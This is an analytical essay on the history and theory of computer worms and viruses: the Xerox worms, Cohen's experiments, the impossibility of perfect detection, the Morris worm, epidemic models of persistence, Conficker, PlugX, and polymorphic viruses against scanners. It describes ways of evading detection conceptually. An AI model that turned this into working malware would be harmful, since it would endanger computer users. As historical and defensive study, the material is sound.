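### The night the Xerox worms crashed

The worms that John Shoch and Jon Hupp ran at Xerox got out of control. Their local network had more than 100 Alto computers, many of them idle at night. Each worm had several segments, each on a different machine. The segments exchanged status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine for a replacement. Idle Altos ran a memory test that could accept a new program over the network. The worms relied on this test to spread, so they could not take over a machine that somebody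 was using.

Shoch and Hupp describe five applications of their worms. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, another made wake-up calls by telephone, and a third tested the network connections of up to 120 machines. Spafford credits the worms with reclaiming file space and delivering mail, but neither job is among the five.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed computers. They suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted. Each time the worm loaded this copy onto a new machine, the machine crashed, so the worm was still short of a segment and tried another machine. Some of the computers were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a packet they could send to shut down every running worm. This stopped the worm, but 100 machines around the building had crashed.

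A worm could also grow too large without any corruption. If a fault split the network in two, each segment of a two-segment worm would lose contact with the other and start a replacement, leaving two worms when the connection returned. Shoch and Hupp improved the checks and added a separate program that could restrict or shut down any worm that grew beyond a set limit. After the test period the worms ran reliably, one of them for over a month.

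### How a virus infects a program

Elk Cloner was an early virus that spread without permission. Richard Skrenta, a high-school student in Pittsburgh, wrote it for the Apple II. Spafford dates its release to 1981, though other histories give 1982. Many Apple disks carried a copy of the operating system, and if a user started the computer from an infected disk, the altered system could infect other disks. Dewdney's *Computer Recreations* quotes Skrenta as saying that the virus infested all his friends' disks and reached his maths teacher's. Two programmers in Brescia, Italy, designed a similar virus and considered releasing it through the city's biggest computer shop, but decided against it.

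A virus can attach itself to a program in several ways. Spafford explains that most viruses add their code to the host and change its start-up information so that the virus runs first. The host then works normally, and the only visible sign may be that its file has grown. Other viruses, including nearly all that infect the computer's start-up code, take the host's place and run the original program as a subroutine. A few overwrite part or all of the host, which can stop it from working. A Core War warrior wins by damaging the other program, but a virus usually benefits from leaving its host intact, because people will keep running and sharing it.

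The simplest viruses run only briefly before handing control to the host. The most successful viruses on early PCs stayed in memory after the host had finished. Under MS-DOS, the usual PC operating system, programs opened files through a system routine whose address was stored in a table. A virus could replace that address with its own, so that every request to open a file ran the virus first. It could then infect whatever programs the user opened until the computer restarted.

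A virus also needs some way to recognise programs it has already infected. Otherwise it may infect the same program repeatedly, making it larger and slower each time. An example virus in Cohen's 1987 paper puts the line 1234567 at the start of every program it infects and skips any program that already has it. But anyone who knows the line can search for it to find infected programs, or add it to clean programs so that the virus skips them.

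Another virus can use such marks too. Brain, which appeared in January 1986, was the first significant virus for MS-DOS. DenZuk, a later virus from Indonesia, looked for disks infected with Brain and overwrote Brain with a copy of itself.

Somebody had already used a similar method to remove a game called Animal, which copied itself into other users' directories whenever anyone played it. Dewdney tells how the copies filled a company's disks until a new version appeared that copied itself twice per game and overwrote the old ones. On a set date a year later, each new copy ran one last game, displayed a goodbye message and deleted itself. Skrenta also wrote a program to destroy his virus, but it never worked as well as the virus did. Cohen explains that removing a virus is difficult because it can reinfect cleaned programs if the system keeps running during the clean-up, so the cure may have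 to spread faster than the virus.

### Cohen's experiments

On 3 November 1983, Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, thought of an experiment to present at a weekly security seminar. His adviser, Len Adleman, suggested the name "virus". Cohen (1984) recounts in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* that writing the virus for a shared VAX computer took eight hours. With the administrators' permission, he demonstrated it to the seminar a week later.

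Cohen wanted to show that a virus could take over without exploiting any bugs. He put one at the beginning of a new program that displayed the computer's file structure, then announced the program on the system's bulletin board. A program on a shared computer normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, so if Alice runs an infected program, the virus can alter her other programs. If Bob then runs one of those, the virus can alter his too. Sooner or later an administrator runs an infected program, and the virus gains access to everything.

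For safety, Cohen carried out each infection by hand, kept records of where the virus went, and encrypted its parts. The virus did no damage, and he removed it afterwards. In all five trials he gained full control of the system within an hour, with an average time of under 30 minutes and a fastest time of under five. Each infection took less than half a second, so users noticed no delay, and the virus infected even people who knew that an attack was under way. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments, including monitoring that might have helped track viruses.

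In July 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a system designed to protect military secrets. Its rules, known as the Bell-LaPadula model, stop users from reading files above their security level or writing to files below it. This keeps secrets from leaking downwards, but it allows someone with a high clearance to run a program written by someone with a low one. Cohen's virus spread from lower levels to higher ones this way. He had never used this type of computer before, and the first infection came after 18 hours of work. He used a machine set aside for the test, so the result showed that the attack was possible but not how fast the virus would spread among real users.

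The following month he began measuring how users shared programs on working systems. From these records he estimated how many other users a virus would reach from each type of account, and how long this would take:

| Starting account | System 1: users reached | System 1: minutes | System 2: users reached | System 2: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 22 | 0 | 160 | 1 |
| Administrator | 1 | 0 | 78 | 120 |
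| Ordinary user | 5 | 18 | 24 | 600 |

A few people accounted for most of the sharing. Administrators were a particular risk because they tended to try new programs as soon as somebody announced them. Cohen recommended that they use a separate account for everyday work, which would slow a virus without preventing anyone from sharing programs.

The estimates come from few users and leave out people whose programs nobody shared. They also include only infection along the paths Cohen recorded, and he noted that the monitoring missed some. The five trials are better evidence of speed, though they all took place on one computer, with a program that Cohen had advertised to its users.

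### What Cohen counted as a virus

Cohen's mathematical definition treats programs as strings of symbols in a machine's memory and does not mention host programs. A set of strings is viral for a particular machine if, whenever the machine runs a string from the set, it later writes a string from the same set somewhere else. The set needs only one string if the virus makes exact copies of itself, but several if the virus changes as it spreads.

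Whether a string is a virus depends on the machine that runs it. An Apple II virus is just data to a machine that cannot run Apple II code. Cohen also proved that any finite string is a virus for some machine, since someone could always design a machine that responds to that string by copying it.

Spafford's objection that the definition includes compilers and editors applies even to ordinary network file-transfer programs. Cohen accepted at least part of this objection. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), he called a compiler that compiles a new version of itself a legitimate virus. He also described a useful virus that would ask the user's permission and then compress programs to save disk space. Spafford replied that most people in the field regard a "good virus" as a contradiction in terms.

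A detector that applied Cohen's definition strictly would therefore flag tools that people need. Whether a program is unwelcome depends partly on whether its user has agreed to what it does, and a detector cannot determine that from the code alone.

### Why a perfect detector is impossible

Cohen's proof works just as well if a virus must have a host program. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given the code of any program, D always finishes, and it always answers correctly whether the program is a virus. Cohen shows that D cannot exist:

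1. Write a new program, C, that contains a copy of D and some code for infecting other programs.
2. When C runs, it first gives its own code to D as data.
3. If D answers that C is a virus, C stops without infecting anything.
4. If D answers that C is not a virus, C infects another program.

In the third step, D classifies C as a virus, but C never infects anything. In the fourth, D classifies C as harmless, but C spreads. These are the only two answers D can give, and both are wrong, so the assumption that D is always right must be false.

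The argument resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. It applies to any detection method that a program can carry out. Suppose D runs a suspect program inside a simulated computer to see what it does. If D tests C this way, the simulated C would start its own copy of D, which would simulate C again, and so on without end. D would never give an answer, and a perfect detector must give one for every program.

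Keeping D secret can make it harder to beat in practice, but cannot make it perfect. An attacker who has never seen D may be unable to write C, but C is still a possible program, and D would still misclassify it.

The proof applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a detector on a much larger machine could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is hopeless in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8,192</sup> possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

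### What detectors can still do

The proof rules out a detector that always answers and is always right. Detectors that make mistakes are still possible, and some may be very useful.

A detector can catch every virus if it flags every doubtful case and accepts some false alarms. For example, it could flag any program containing code that might alter another program. If somebody builds C around this detector, the detector flags C, and C stops without infecting anything. The alarm is false, but there is no contradiction, because the detector was not assumed to be always right. But it will also flag compilers and installation programs.

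Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance. Suppose 10 programs out of 10,000 contain a virus, and a detector flags all 10 along with 1 per cent of the clean ones. About 100 of its roughly 110 warnings would be false. Cohen thought people might accept many false alarms, and even some missed viruses, if the detector still caught many others.

A detector can also be limited to viruses that somebody has already studied. The mark 1234567 immediately identifies Cohen's example, and later scanning programs searched for signatures, byte patterns from known viruses. Cohen wrote that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, and that for any particular scheme there is a virus that evades it. The first claim needs qualifying, because David Chess and Steve White of IBM later proved that some viruses change as they copy themselves, so that no program can recognise all their forms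 without also flagging something else. Their example, like C, contains the detector that it contradicts.

A system can also limit a virus's spread without detecting it. According to Cohen, a virus can reach everyone on a system when users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and the computer can run it as a program. A virus cannot spread through messages that a system only displays and never runs. Another method is to count how many times people have passed a file on and block it above a set limit. With a limit of one, a user can accept programs from a trusted colleague without having to trust everyone the colleague deals with.

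Cohen concluded that complete isolation was the only policy anyone could prove safe, but it would prevent people from benefiting from one another's work. Less drastic restrictions have to track where information has gone, and since exact tracking is impractical, they tend to block harmless files as well.

### The worm that ignored one answer in seven

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm that reached the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. His father was the Robert Morris whose program had ended Darwin. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes how the worm collected information about users and other computers, broke into those computers through software flaws, and started a copy of itself on each. It reached thousands of computers. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who call it a virus in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, put the size of the internet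 at about 60,000 computers.

Morris's worm, like a virus that marks its hosts, had to limit repeated infections. Many copies on one machine would slow it down and attract attention, so a newly arrived copy checked whether another was already running. If so, one of the two was supposed to shut down. But defenders could easily protect a machine by running a small program that imitated the worm's reply, so that new copies would treat the machine as already infected.

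To defeat this fake immunity, Morris made the worm ignore signs of an existing infection about one time in seven. A machine giving a false reply would then have a 6/7 chance of keeping out any single copy, but only a 21 per cent chance of keeping out ten in a row.

The same rule let copies accumulate on machines that really were infected. Suppose that every machine already has one copy and that each copy sends out seven new ones an hour. If the check always worked, each machine would still have one copy after six hours. With the one-in-seven rule, one of the seven new copies stays, so the number doubles every hour and reaches 64 per machine after six hours. If the worm had ignored the check only one time in 70, the number would have grown by 10 per cent an hour, to fewer than two copies per machine over the same period.

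The real worm spread less regularly than this, and the rule was not the only cause of the overload. Copies that were due to shut down also contributed, because they kept working for a while first. The extra copies soon took up so much processing time that some machines became unusable. Restarting a machine cleared its memory, but other infected computers could reinfect it within minutes. Morris's worm had no equivalent of the single packet that Shoch and Hupp could use to stop all their worms, and the disruption lasted for days.

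## Why some infections last for years after removal begins

Restarting a computer removed the 1988 worm but left the computer open to reinfection. How long a virus or worm lasts therefore depends on how fast it spreads compared with how fast people remove it.

### The basic model

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM analysed this race with a model borrowed from the study of infectious diseases. *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, a later review, calls their work the first complete application of mathematical models to the spread of viruses. In the simplest version, every machine is either infected or clean, and any machine can infect any other. Each infected machine makes b infectious contacts a week, and owners clean infected machines at a rate of d per week. A cleaned machine can catch the virus again. If i is the infected share of all machines, then

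rate of change of i = b × i × (1 − i) − d × i.

The factor 1 − i is there because contact with a machine that already has the virus makes no difference.

Suppose that each infected machine infects b = 0.3 others a week while the virus is rare, and that owners clean a fraction d = 0.2 of infected machines a week. At first, 1,000 infected machines infect about 300 others in a week and owners clean 200, so the total grows by 10 per cent. As the virus spreads, more contacts reach machines that already have it. Once a third of machines are infected, only two-thirds of contacts cause new infections, so 1,000 infected machines infect 200 others a week, as many as owners clean. The infected share then stays at 1 − d/b, or one third. The virus remains in the population indefinitely, even though the average infection lasts only five weeks.

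If owners remove infections faster and d rises to 0.3, the epidemic threshold, the steady share falls to zero. The decline at this threshold is very slow. An infected share of one third falls to about 5 per cent after a year and is still above 1 per cent after five years. If d rises to 0.4 instead, less than 0.1 per cent of machines are infected after a year.

A single clean-up has no lasting effect unless b or d changes for good. In the first example, if a campaign halved the infected share to a sixth, the share would be back at 30 per cent in about 22 weeks. Something similar happened in March 1992, after news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on huge numbers of PCs on the 6th. People rushed to check their computers and found Stoned, the most common virus of the time, about three times as often as Michelangelo. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) report in *Computer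 Viruses: A Global Perspective* that virus incidents fell for a few months afterwards and then rose again.

### Rare viruses that did not die out

White, Kephart and Chess had six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. They found that a virus took months or years to become widespread, and that even the most common viruses reached only a small percentage of computers. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) attributes the slow growth to localised software exchange. If people mostly swap disks with the same few colleagues, a virus soon runs out of nearby machines to infect.

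The low level at which viruses settled is harder to explain. With b at 0.3, the steady share of infected machines is between zero and 1 per cent only if d is between 0.297 and 0.3. If d were 0.29, the virus would infect over 3 per cent of machines, and if it were 0.31, the virus would die out. It would be a strange coincidence if many unrelated viruses all fell into such a narrow range.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied how long viruses persist, using reports of 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000. Many disappeared within two months. The survivors then died out at a steady rate, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for viruses in start-up code or documents and six to nine months for those that infected program files. With a 14-month lifetime, about 8 per cent of the survivors would still be around three years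 later, even though anti-virus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks of the first report. The true lifetimes may be longer, because Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani counted only viruses that both appeared and disappeared during the four years.

Their explanation was that some machines have far more connections than others. In this version of the model, a virus spreads only along links between machines, and λ is the rate at which it crosses one link divided by the removal rate. A standard approximation puts the threshold at

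λ = (average number of links) / (average of the squared number of links).

If 1,000 machines have six links each, the threshold is 6/36, or one sixth. If 990 of them instead have four links each and the other ten have 204, the average is still six, but the average square is 432, so the threshold falls to 1/72. The ten well-connected machines, or hubs, make it easier for a virus to persist by lowering the threshold to a twelfth of its earlier value. A hub is more likely to catch the virus because it has so many links, and it then passes the virus on to many others.

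In a scale-free network, a few machines have very many links, and the average squared number of links per machine keeps growing as the network gets larger, so the threshold approaches zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks of up to 8.5 million machines with an average of six links, and found that a virus could persist even when it spread very slowly. For small λ, the infected share is roughly 2e<sup>−1/(3λ)</sup>. This gives about 7 per cent when λ is 0.1 and 0.25 per cent when λ is 0.05, although both values of λ are below the threshold of one sixth for a uniform network. A virus can therefore be both rare and persistent over a wide range of removal rates.

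They did not measure the network over which the viruses spread, which weakens their argument. They argued that email contacts should resemble the internet's connections, and that other viruses must spread over similar networks because their survival curves were similar. Some of the viruses in the data spread on floppy disks, and nobody had mapped who exchanged disks with whom.

### Finite networks and reinfected hubs

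Real networks are finite, so no machine has unlimited links and the threshold is not quite zero. In a million-machine network like the simulated ones, the best-connected machine would have about 3,000 links, and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.048. With 100 million machines, the threshold falls only to 0.036. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, still warns against ignoring the uneven distribution of links, because models that assume a uniform network can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

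The formula also treats the links as constantly reshuffled. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, found that when the links are fixed and machines can be reinfected, the threshold can vanish even in networks that are less uneven than scale-free ones. A hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting one another. Suppose λ is 0.05 and about 5 per cent of an infected hub's neighbours have the virus. When somebody cleans the hub, each infected neighbour has roughly a 5 per cent chance of reinfecting it before being cleaned itself. A hub with 200 neighbours then has about a 39 per cent chance of being reinfected, compared with 99 per cent for a hub with 2,000.

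Permanent immunity breaks this cycle, and models that include it have a threshold above zero on less uneven networks. Deleting a virus therefore has a different effect from repairing the flaw that let it in. Temporary immunity may not be enough. *Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power-Law Networks* (2026) proves that the threshold remains zero on power-law networks if machines eventually become vulnerable again.

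In these models, every infection on a finite network eventually dies out, because at some point owners happen to clean every infected machine before any of them infects another. *The effects of individual versus community-influenced isolation on SIS epidemic persistence* (2025) explains that researchers therefore study how long extinction takes. Above the threshold, this time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so a virus that soon dies out in a small office may last far longer on the internet.

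### When the machines change

All these models keep b and d constant, but they can change a great deal over several years. White, Kephart and Chess concluded that changes in the computers people used, and not anti-virus software, caused the main rises and falls in the viruses they followed:

- Brain infected floppy disks and became active when a computer started from one. It declined once most PCs started from a hard disk.
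- Stoned spread only through a PC's first floppy drive. It began on 5.25-inch disks and declined as 3.5-inch drives took over.
- Jerusalem infected program files and often stopped Windows from starting. As Windows became popular, more users had to get rid of the virus before they could go back to work, even if they didn't know they had it.

Many viruses in start-up code could spread under Windows without causing obvious trouble. In 1994 the IBM researchers predicted that start-up viruses would become more common while file viruses continued to decline, and by mid-1995 start-up viruses caused nearly 90 per cent of incidents. Even old anti-virus programs could detect all the common viruses of both kinds, so disguise cannot explain why start-up viruses were more common.

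### Conficker after six years

Conficker, a Windows worm first detected in November 2008, is a good test of how long removal takes after the attackers give up. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version also spread through USB drives and weak passwords. Conficker turned off Windows updates and anti-virus products, which made it harder to remove.

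Every day, infected machines used a formula to generate 250 new internet addresses and tried to contact their controllers there. Defenders worked out the formula and took over the addresses. They set up a sinkhole, a server that records which machines try to make contact. The attackers lost control of most of the worm's copies in 2009.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) compared 62 countries in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, using the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014. They had to count IP addresses, which identify internet connections, rather than machines. A German address typically changed every day, while a Dutch one could last for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse than it was. They therefore counted the addresses seen in each hour. This misses machines that are switched off, but it allows a fair comparison of how fast the numbers fell.

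Infections peaked around the end of 2010. In the median country they then fell by 0.9 per cent a week, or 37 per cent a year. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the study. At that rate of decline, a million infections would take almost 15 years to fall below 1,000. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still routinely making contact nearly seven years after the worm appeared.

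The decline is not enough to show how often owners cleaned their machines, because removing 1 per cent of infections a week with hardly any reinfection would have the same effect as removing 10 per cent while 9 per cent came back. Asghari and colleagues treat the decline mainly as a measure of clean-up, but two North American internet providers told them that some customers caught the worm again soon after removing it, while others ignored repeated warnings. They gave up on standard epidemic models partly because one that fitted the data reasonably well assumed no reinfection, and for some countries very different combinations of rates fitted equally well.

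In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. People with infected machines were apparently slower than average to replace them. Several countries had set up national centres to help users clean their computers, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. The comparison included so few of these countries that a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

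Infections peaked much higher in countries with a lot of unlicensed software. After allowing for differences in technological development, the peak per vulnerable user was 5.5 times higher in countries one standard deviation above the average for unlicensed software than in countries one standard deviation below it. This is probably because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates, which would have repaired the flaw and helped to remove the worm.

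### PlugX and the infected flash drives

PlugX is a family of programs for controlling other people's computers. One version, from July 2020, also spread as a worm on USB flash drives. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop it. An infected drive appeared to contain an ordinary folder. Opening the folder showed the user's files but also installed PlugX, which then copied itself to any other drive plugged into that computer.

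The PlugX worm requested instructions from a fixed IP address that its operators had stopped using. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia bought the address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that 2.5 million addresses from more than 170 countries contacted it over six months. The daily count of 90,000 to 100,000 addresses is a better guide to the number of infected machines, since one machine can use many addresses in that time. But the daily count excludes machines without an internet connection, which the worm could reach on a drive.

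PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and Sekoia could now send it. The command cleaned the computer but left the drive infected, so plugging the drive in and opening it again could reinfect the computer. Aimé and Meslay also wrote a program to clean both, but it could clean only drives that were plugged in at the time, and it had to move users' files. They called the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of the way it spread.

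The clean-up campaign mostly used the simpler command. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected addresses, but only ten carried out disinfections. The campaign sent 59,475 disinfection messages to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address. Some addresses probably served several machines, and the worm may also have reinfected some machines from a drive.

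In the United States, the FBI used the command under nine court warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department says that it removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, whose owners typically did not know about the infection. A reader commenting on Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) contrasted this with 45,000 US addresses linked to the worm. Machines change addresses, and some had probably been cleaned or replaced already, so the gap does not mean that 40,000 machines remained infected. Senki's *PlugX Infections*, an undated page written after the French operation began, puts the number of infected devices at about 9,000 but does not explain the count.

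### Old code on neglected machines

Conficker and PlugX both persisted after their operators no longer controlled them, although their code had stopped changing. New infections and neglected machines were enough to sustain them.

Neglect can make a worm seem to become harder to remove, even when the worm itself does not change. Suppose a million machines each hold an identical copy of a worm that no longer spreads. The owners of 900,000 machines remove 5 per cent of their remaining copies each week, while the owners of the other 100,000 remove only 0.5 per cent. At first, about 4.6 per cent of all copies disappear each week. After two years, about 64,000 copies are left, and the weekly loss has dropped to 0.8 per cent because 93 per cent of those copies are on the neglected machines.

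The number of Conficker infections in most countries fell by a fairly constant percentage each week from its peak until 2014, so the decline did not slow down like this. Perhaps the more careful owners had cleaned their machines before the decline began.

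## Polymorphic viruses and scanners: does removal breed harder code?

Virus code generally became much harder to recognise between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, although Conficker lasted for years without its code changing. This trend resembles antibiotic resistance, where a drug kills most of the bacteria and the resistant ones multiply. Whether removal had the same effect on viruses depends on where the harder code came from.

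### Signatures

The simplest scanners have a list of signatures, which are byte patterns from known viruses, and flag any file that contains one. *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) cites a standard search method that finds a pattern of length M in a program of length N in at most N + M steps, and often in only about N/M. Searching a 16,000-byte program for a 16-byte signature might therefore take only about 1,000 steps.

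Very short signatures cause false alarms. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte patterns, and an 18-gigabyte disk has about 18 billion places where one could start. If the disk is full of compressed music, as in an example Spinellis gives, any particular pattern will probably turn up by chance. A longer signature avoids this problem, but a new version of the virus is more likely to differ from it.

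The list also needed frequent updates. In the early 1990s, up to several dozen new MS-DOS viruses appeared each week. Spafford thought a slightly outdated list was still adequate for most users, because few of the new viruses became widespread.

Some viruses hid by intercepting requests to read the disk. When a scanner tried to read an infected part, the virus returned what a clean disk would have contained. Brain already used a form of this disguise in 1986. The disguise worked only while the virus was running, so users could get round it by starting the computer from a clean disk before scanning.

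### Encrypted bodies and changing decryptors

Virus authors also began to encrypt most of the virus with a key that changed from copy to copy. When the infected program ran, a short routine called a decryptor restored the rest. The decryptor could not be encrypted, because the processor had to run it first. In a 1,000-byte virus with a 30-byte decryptor, a new key changes nearly all of the other 970 bytes, but the decryptor stays the same. Scanners could therefore use it as the signature.

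Polymorphic viruses changed the decryptor as well. Mark Washburn wrote an early one, called 1260, around 1990 by modifying the older Vienna virus. Its decryptor did the same job in every copy, but the instructions came in a different order, with useless ones in between. A simple signature for one copy would miss most of the others.

From about 1991, a Bulgarian author known as Dark Avenger made the technique available to others through the Mutation Engine, a module they could attach to their own viruses. Whenever a virus copied itself, the module encrypted the virus's body and wrote a new decryptor. Spafford reports that such toolkits circulated on bulletin boards and that authors used them in several viruses.

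Antivirus companies responded with emulation. The scanner runs a suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no harm. If the program is an encrypted virus, it decrypts its own body there, and the scanner can then search the simulated memory for an ordinary signature, regardless of what the decryptor looks like.

Emulation is slow, and a scanner has to stop at some point or it would never finish checking a clean program. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) describes how some polymorphic viruses, such as the Drill family, contained extra activity meant to confuse emulators.

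### Rewriting the whole virus

Even after decryption, a metamorphic virus has no fixed body to search for. Each time it copies itself, it adds, removes, reorders and replaces instructions throughout its code, including the part that does the rewriting. Two well-known examples appeared in the early 2000s. Zmist took a host program apart and mixed its own instructions with the host's. Simile's rewriting engine made up about nine-tenths of its code.

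Cohen had already proved that no program can correctly classify every possible program as a virus or not. Spinellis showed that even an easier task, deciding whether a given program is an altered copy of a known virus of limited length, is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

The proof uses a standard NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Spinellis imagines a virus that contains a formula, a counter that starts at zero, and a flag that starts as false. Each time it copies itself, it does the following:

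1. It reads the counter as a combination of true and false values and tests the formula with them.
2. If the formula is true, it sets the flag in the copy to true. Otherwise the flag stays as it was.
3. It adds one to the copy's counter.

For the formula "(x or y) and not x", the first four generations look like this:

| Counter | x | y | Formula | Flag passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | False | False | False |
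| 1 | True | False | False | False |
| 2 | False | True | True | True |
| 3 | True | True | False | True |

Suppose a scanner finds a program with the same formula, a counter of 4 and a true flag. To decide whether this program could descend from the original virus, the scanner must work out whether any combination of values makes the formula true. That takes at most four tests with two variables, but 50 variables have about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, and trying them all at a million per second would take nearly 36 years. Better methods are much faster for many formulas, but no known method is fast for all.

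A practical scanner can avoid the problem by reporting every program that contains this copying code, regardless of the flag's value. It will sometimes report a version the virus could never have produced, but few users would mind, and the check is fast. Spinellis was more concerned that viruses might eventually vary so much that any pattern broad enough to catch them all would also match many ordinary programs.

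### Detection by behaviour

Rewriting a virus changes its code but not what the code does. Some antivirus programs therefore watch for suspicious actions, such as an attempt to change the computer's start-up code. Others calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on everything in a file, and recalculate it later to detect changes. This reveals almost any alteration, even by an unknown virus. But some legitimate programs change their own files, which can cause false alarms, and if a file was already infected when its first checksum was calculated, the checker will treat the infected version as normal.

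Later detectors used machine learning. A program learns from many examples which features distinguish malicious files from clean ones, so nobody has to write a rule for each virus. It can sometimes recognise a virus that nobody has studied, but it also makes mistakes, especially with files unlike its training examples.

Iliopoulos and colleagues point out that a good behavioural rule affects all versions of a polymorphic virus equally. If the versions differ only in appearance, none is more likely to escape. Removal can favour some versions over others only if they differ in how easily the detector catches them.

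### What removal does to a mixed population

Suppose there are two types of virus, A and B, with one copy of B for every 10,000 of A. In each round, a scanner removes all but one in 100 copies of A and all but one in ten copies of B, so the ratio of B to A rises tenfold. After four rounds, the two types are equally common.

The next table starts with a million copies of A and assumes that each survivor grows to ten copies before the next round:

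| Rounds completed | Copies of A | Copies of B | B's share | Share of all copies removed in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 98.2% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 94.5% |

B takes over without increasing in number, because A is disappearing. The scanner's overall success rate falls from 99 to 94.5 per cent and will approach 90, although it still removes the same share of each type. The population is now harder to remove, but it has shrunk from a million copies to 200. If survivors multiplied a hundredfold between rounds instead, A would hold steady and B would increase tenfold each round.

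This effect is strong because the scanner checks every copy in every round. If it checked only one copy in ten, 90.1 per cent of A and 91 per cent of B would survive each round, and B would need about 927 rounds to catch up. If B also copied itself 1 per cent more slowly, it would never catch up. Disguise can easily bring a disadvantage like this. Spafford notes that viruses with extra code to confuse researchers tended to be much larger than simple ones, which made them easier to notice.

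Weak selection of this sort would fit the records from the mid-1990s, when even old antivirus programs could detect all the common viruses. Disguised viruses existed by then, but scanners had not made them the most common.

### Which changes a virus can inherit

Type B takes over only if its copies inherit whatever makes it harder to detect, and the copies of a polymorphic virus often don't. Suppose a scanner misses 1 per cent of the forms that an engine produces. A copy with one of these forms survives, but its engine gives each new copy a different form, so the scanner again catches 99 per cent of them.

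The survivor does pass on its engine. If another virus has an engine whose forms escape detection 10 per cent of the time, that virus is a type B, and removal will favour it. But the engine doesn't improve as the virus spreads, so somebody has to write a better one.

There have been a few exceptions. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a variant of the CIH virus that arose when an accident damaged part of its code. The virus did not need that part to copy itself, and most scanners no longer recognised it. A fault in Microsoft Word produced thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are written as macros, small programs that documents can contain. Word often ignored the damaged parts because the original viruses included an instruction to continue after errors. A variant could spread as long as the one command that copied the virus was intact.

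These variants met all three conditions for selection: they differed by chance, they passed the damage on to their copies, and scanners missed some of them. Nobody had designed the damage to evade detection. But Iliopoulos and colleagues don't say how far the variants spread, and a scanner could detect each one with an additional signature.

Viruses can also combine by accident. When two macro viruses infected the same document, their code sometimes merged. The Pinfi virus infected the files of worms, which then carried it to new machines. Security products did not always detect the combination.

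Accidents like these seldom lead to anything more complicated. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that only a fraction of a per cent of random changes to code for a standard PC processor are harmless. Evolution works best when 10 to 40 per cent are. A program has about six chances in a million of surviving ten random changes in a row if 30 per cent of changes are harmless, but only about one chance in 10<sup>23</sup> if half a per cent are. The macro viruses probably produced so many working variants because Word skipped over the errors.

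Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested that malware could get around this by picking up whole working functions from the software around it, instead of changing its own code at random. They predicted that such malware could evolve new behaviour and quickly make behavioural detection ineffective, but they did not build or test such a program.

In one experiment, bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on a new substance. Iliopoulos and colleagues also argued that computer viruses could go through as many generations within weeks. That would require about one generation a minute, and at one a day it would take 86 years. Copies would also have to meet detectors often enough for the better-hidden ones to gain an advantage.

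### Authors, breeders and family trees

People have made most of the lasting changes to viruses. Spafford, who concluded that viruses do not evolve, wrote that some PC viruses had more than a dozen known versions. The differences ranged from two or three instructions to major changes in how the virus spread. Programmers often made these changes to avoid antivirus software.

A malware author can run a scanner on a new version before releasing it and revise the code if the scanner flags it. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a possible case from September 2025. A single user had uploaded many slightly different samples of a program named HONESTCUE to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners. The researchers suspected that the program's developer was testing it against antivirus products.

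A virus author can work out which part of the code the scanner detected and rewrite it, or borrow an engine from somebody else's virus. Dog breeders, by contrast, choose which animals to mate but have to wait for useful variations to appear. Perry's evolver was similar to a breeder in that it chose the highest-scoring warriors from whatever random changes had produced.

A scanner on a user's machine removes the copies of a virus that it recognises. The copies it misses survive, even though the user doesn't want to keep them. If an author tests a virus against a scanner before releasing it, the results shape the code, and the versions it detects may never infect a machine. New viruses can therefore become harder to detect even if removal doesn't change the mix of viruses already in circulation.

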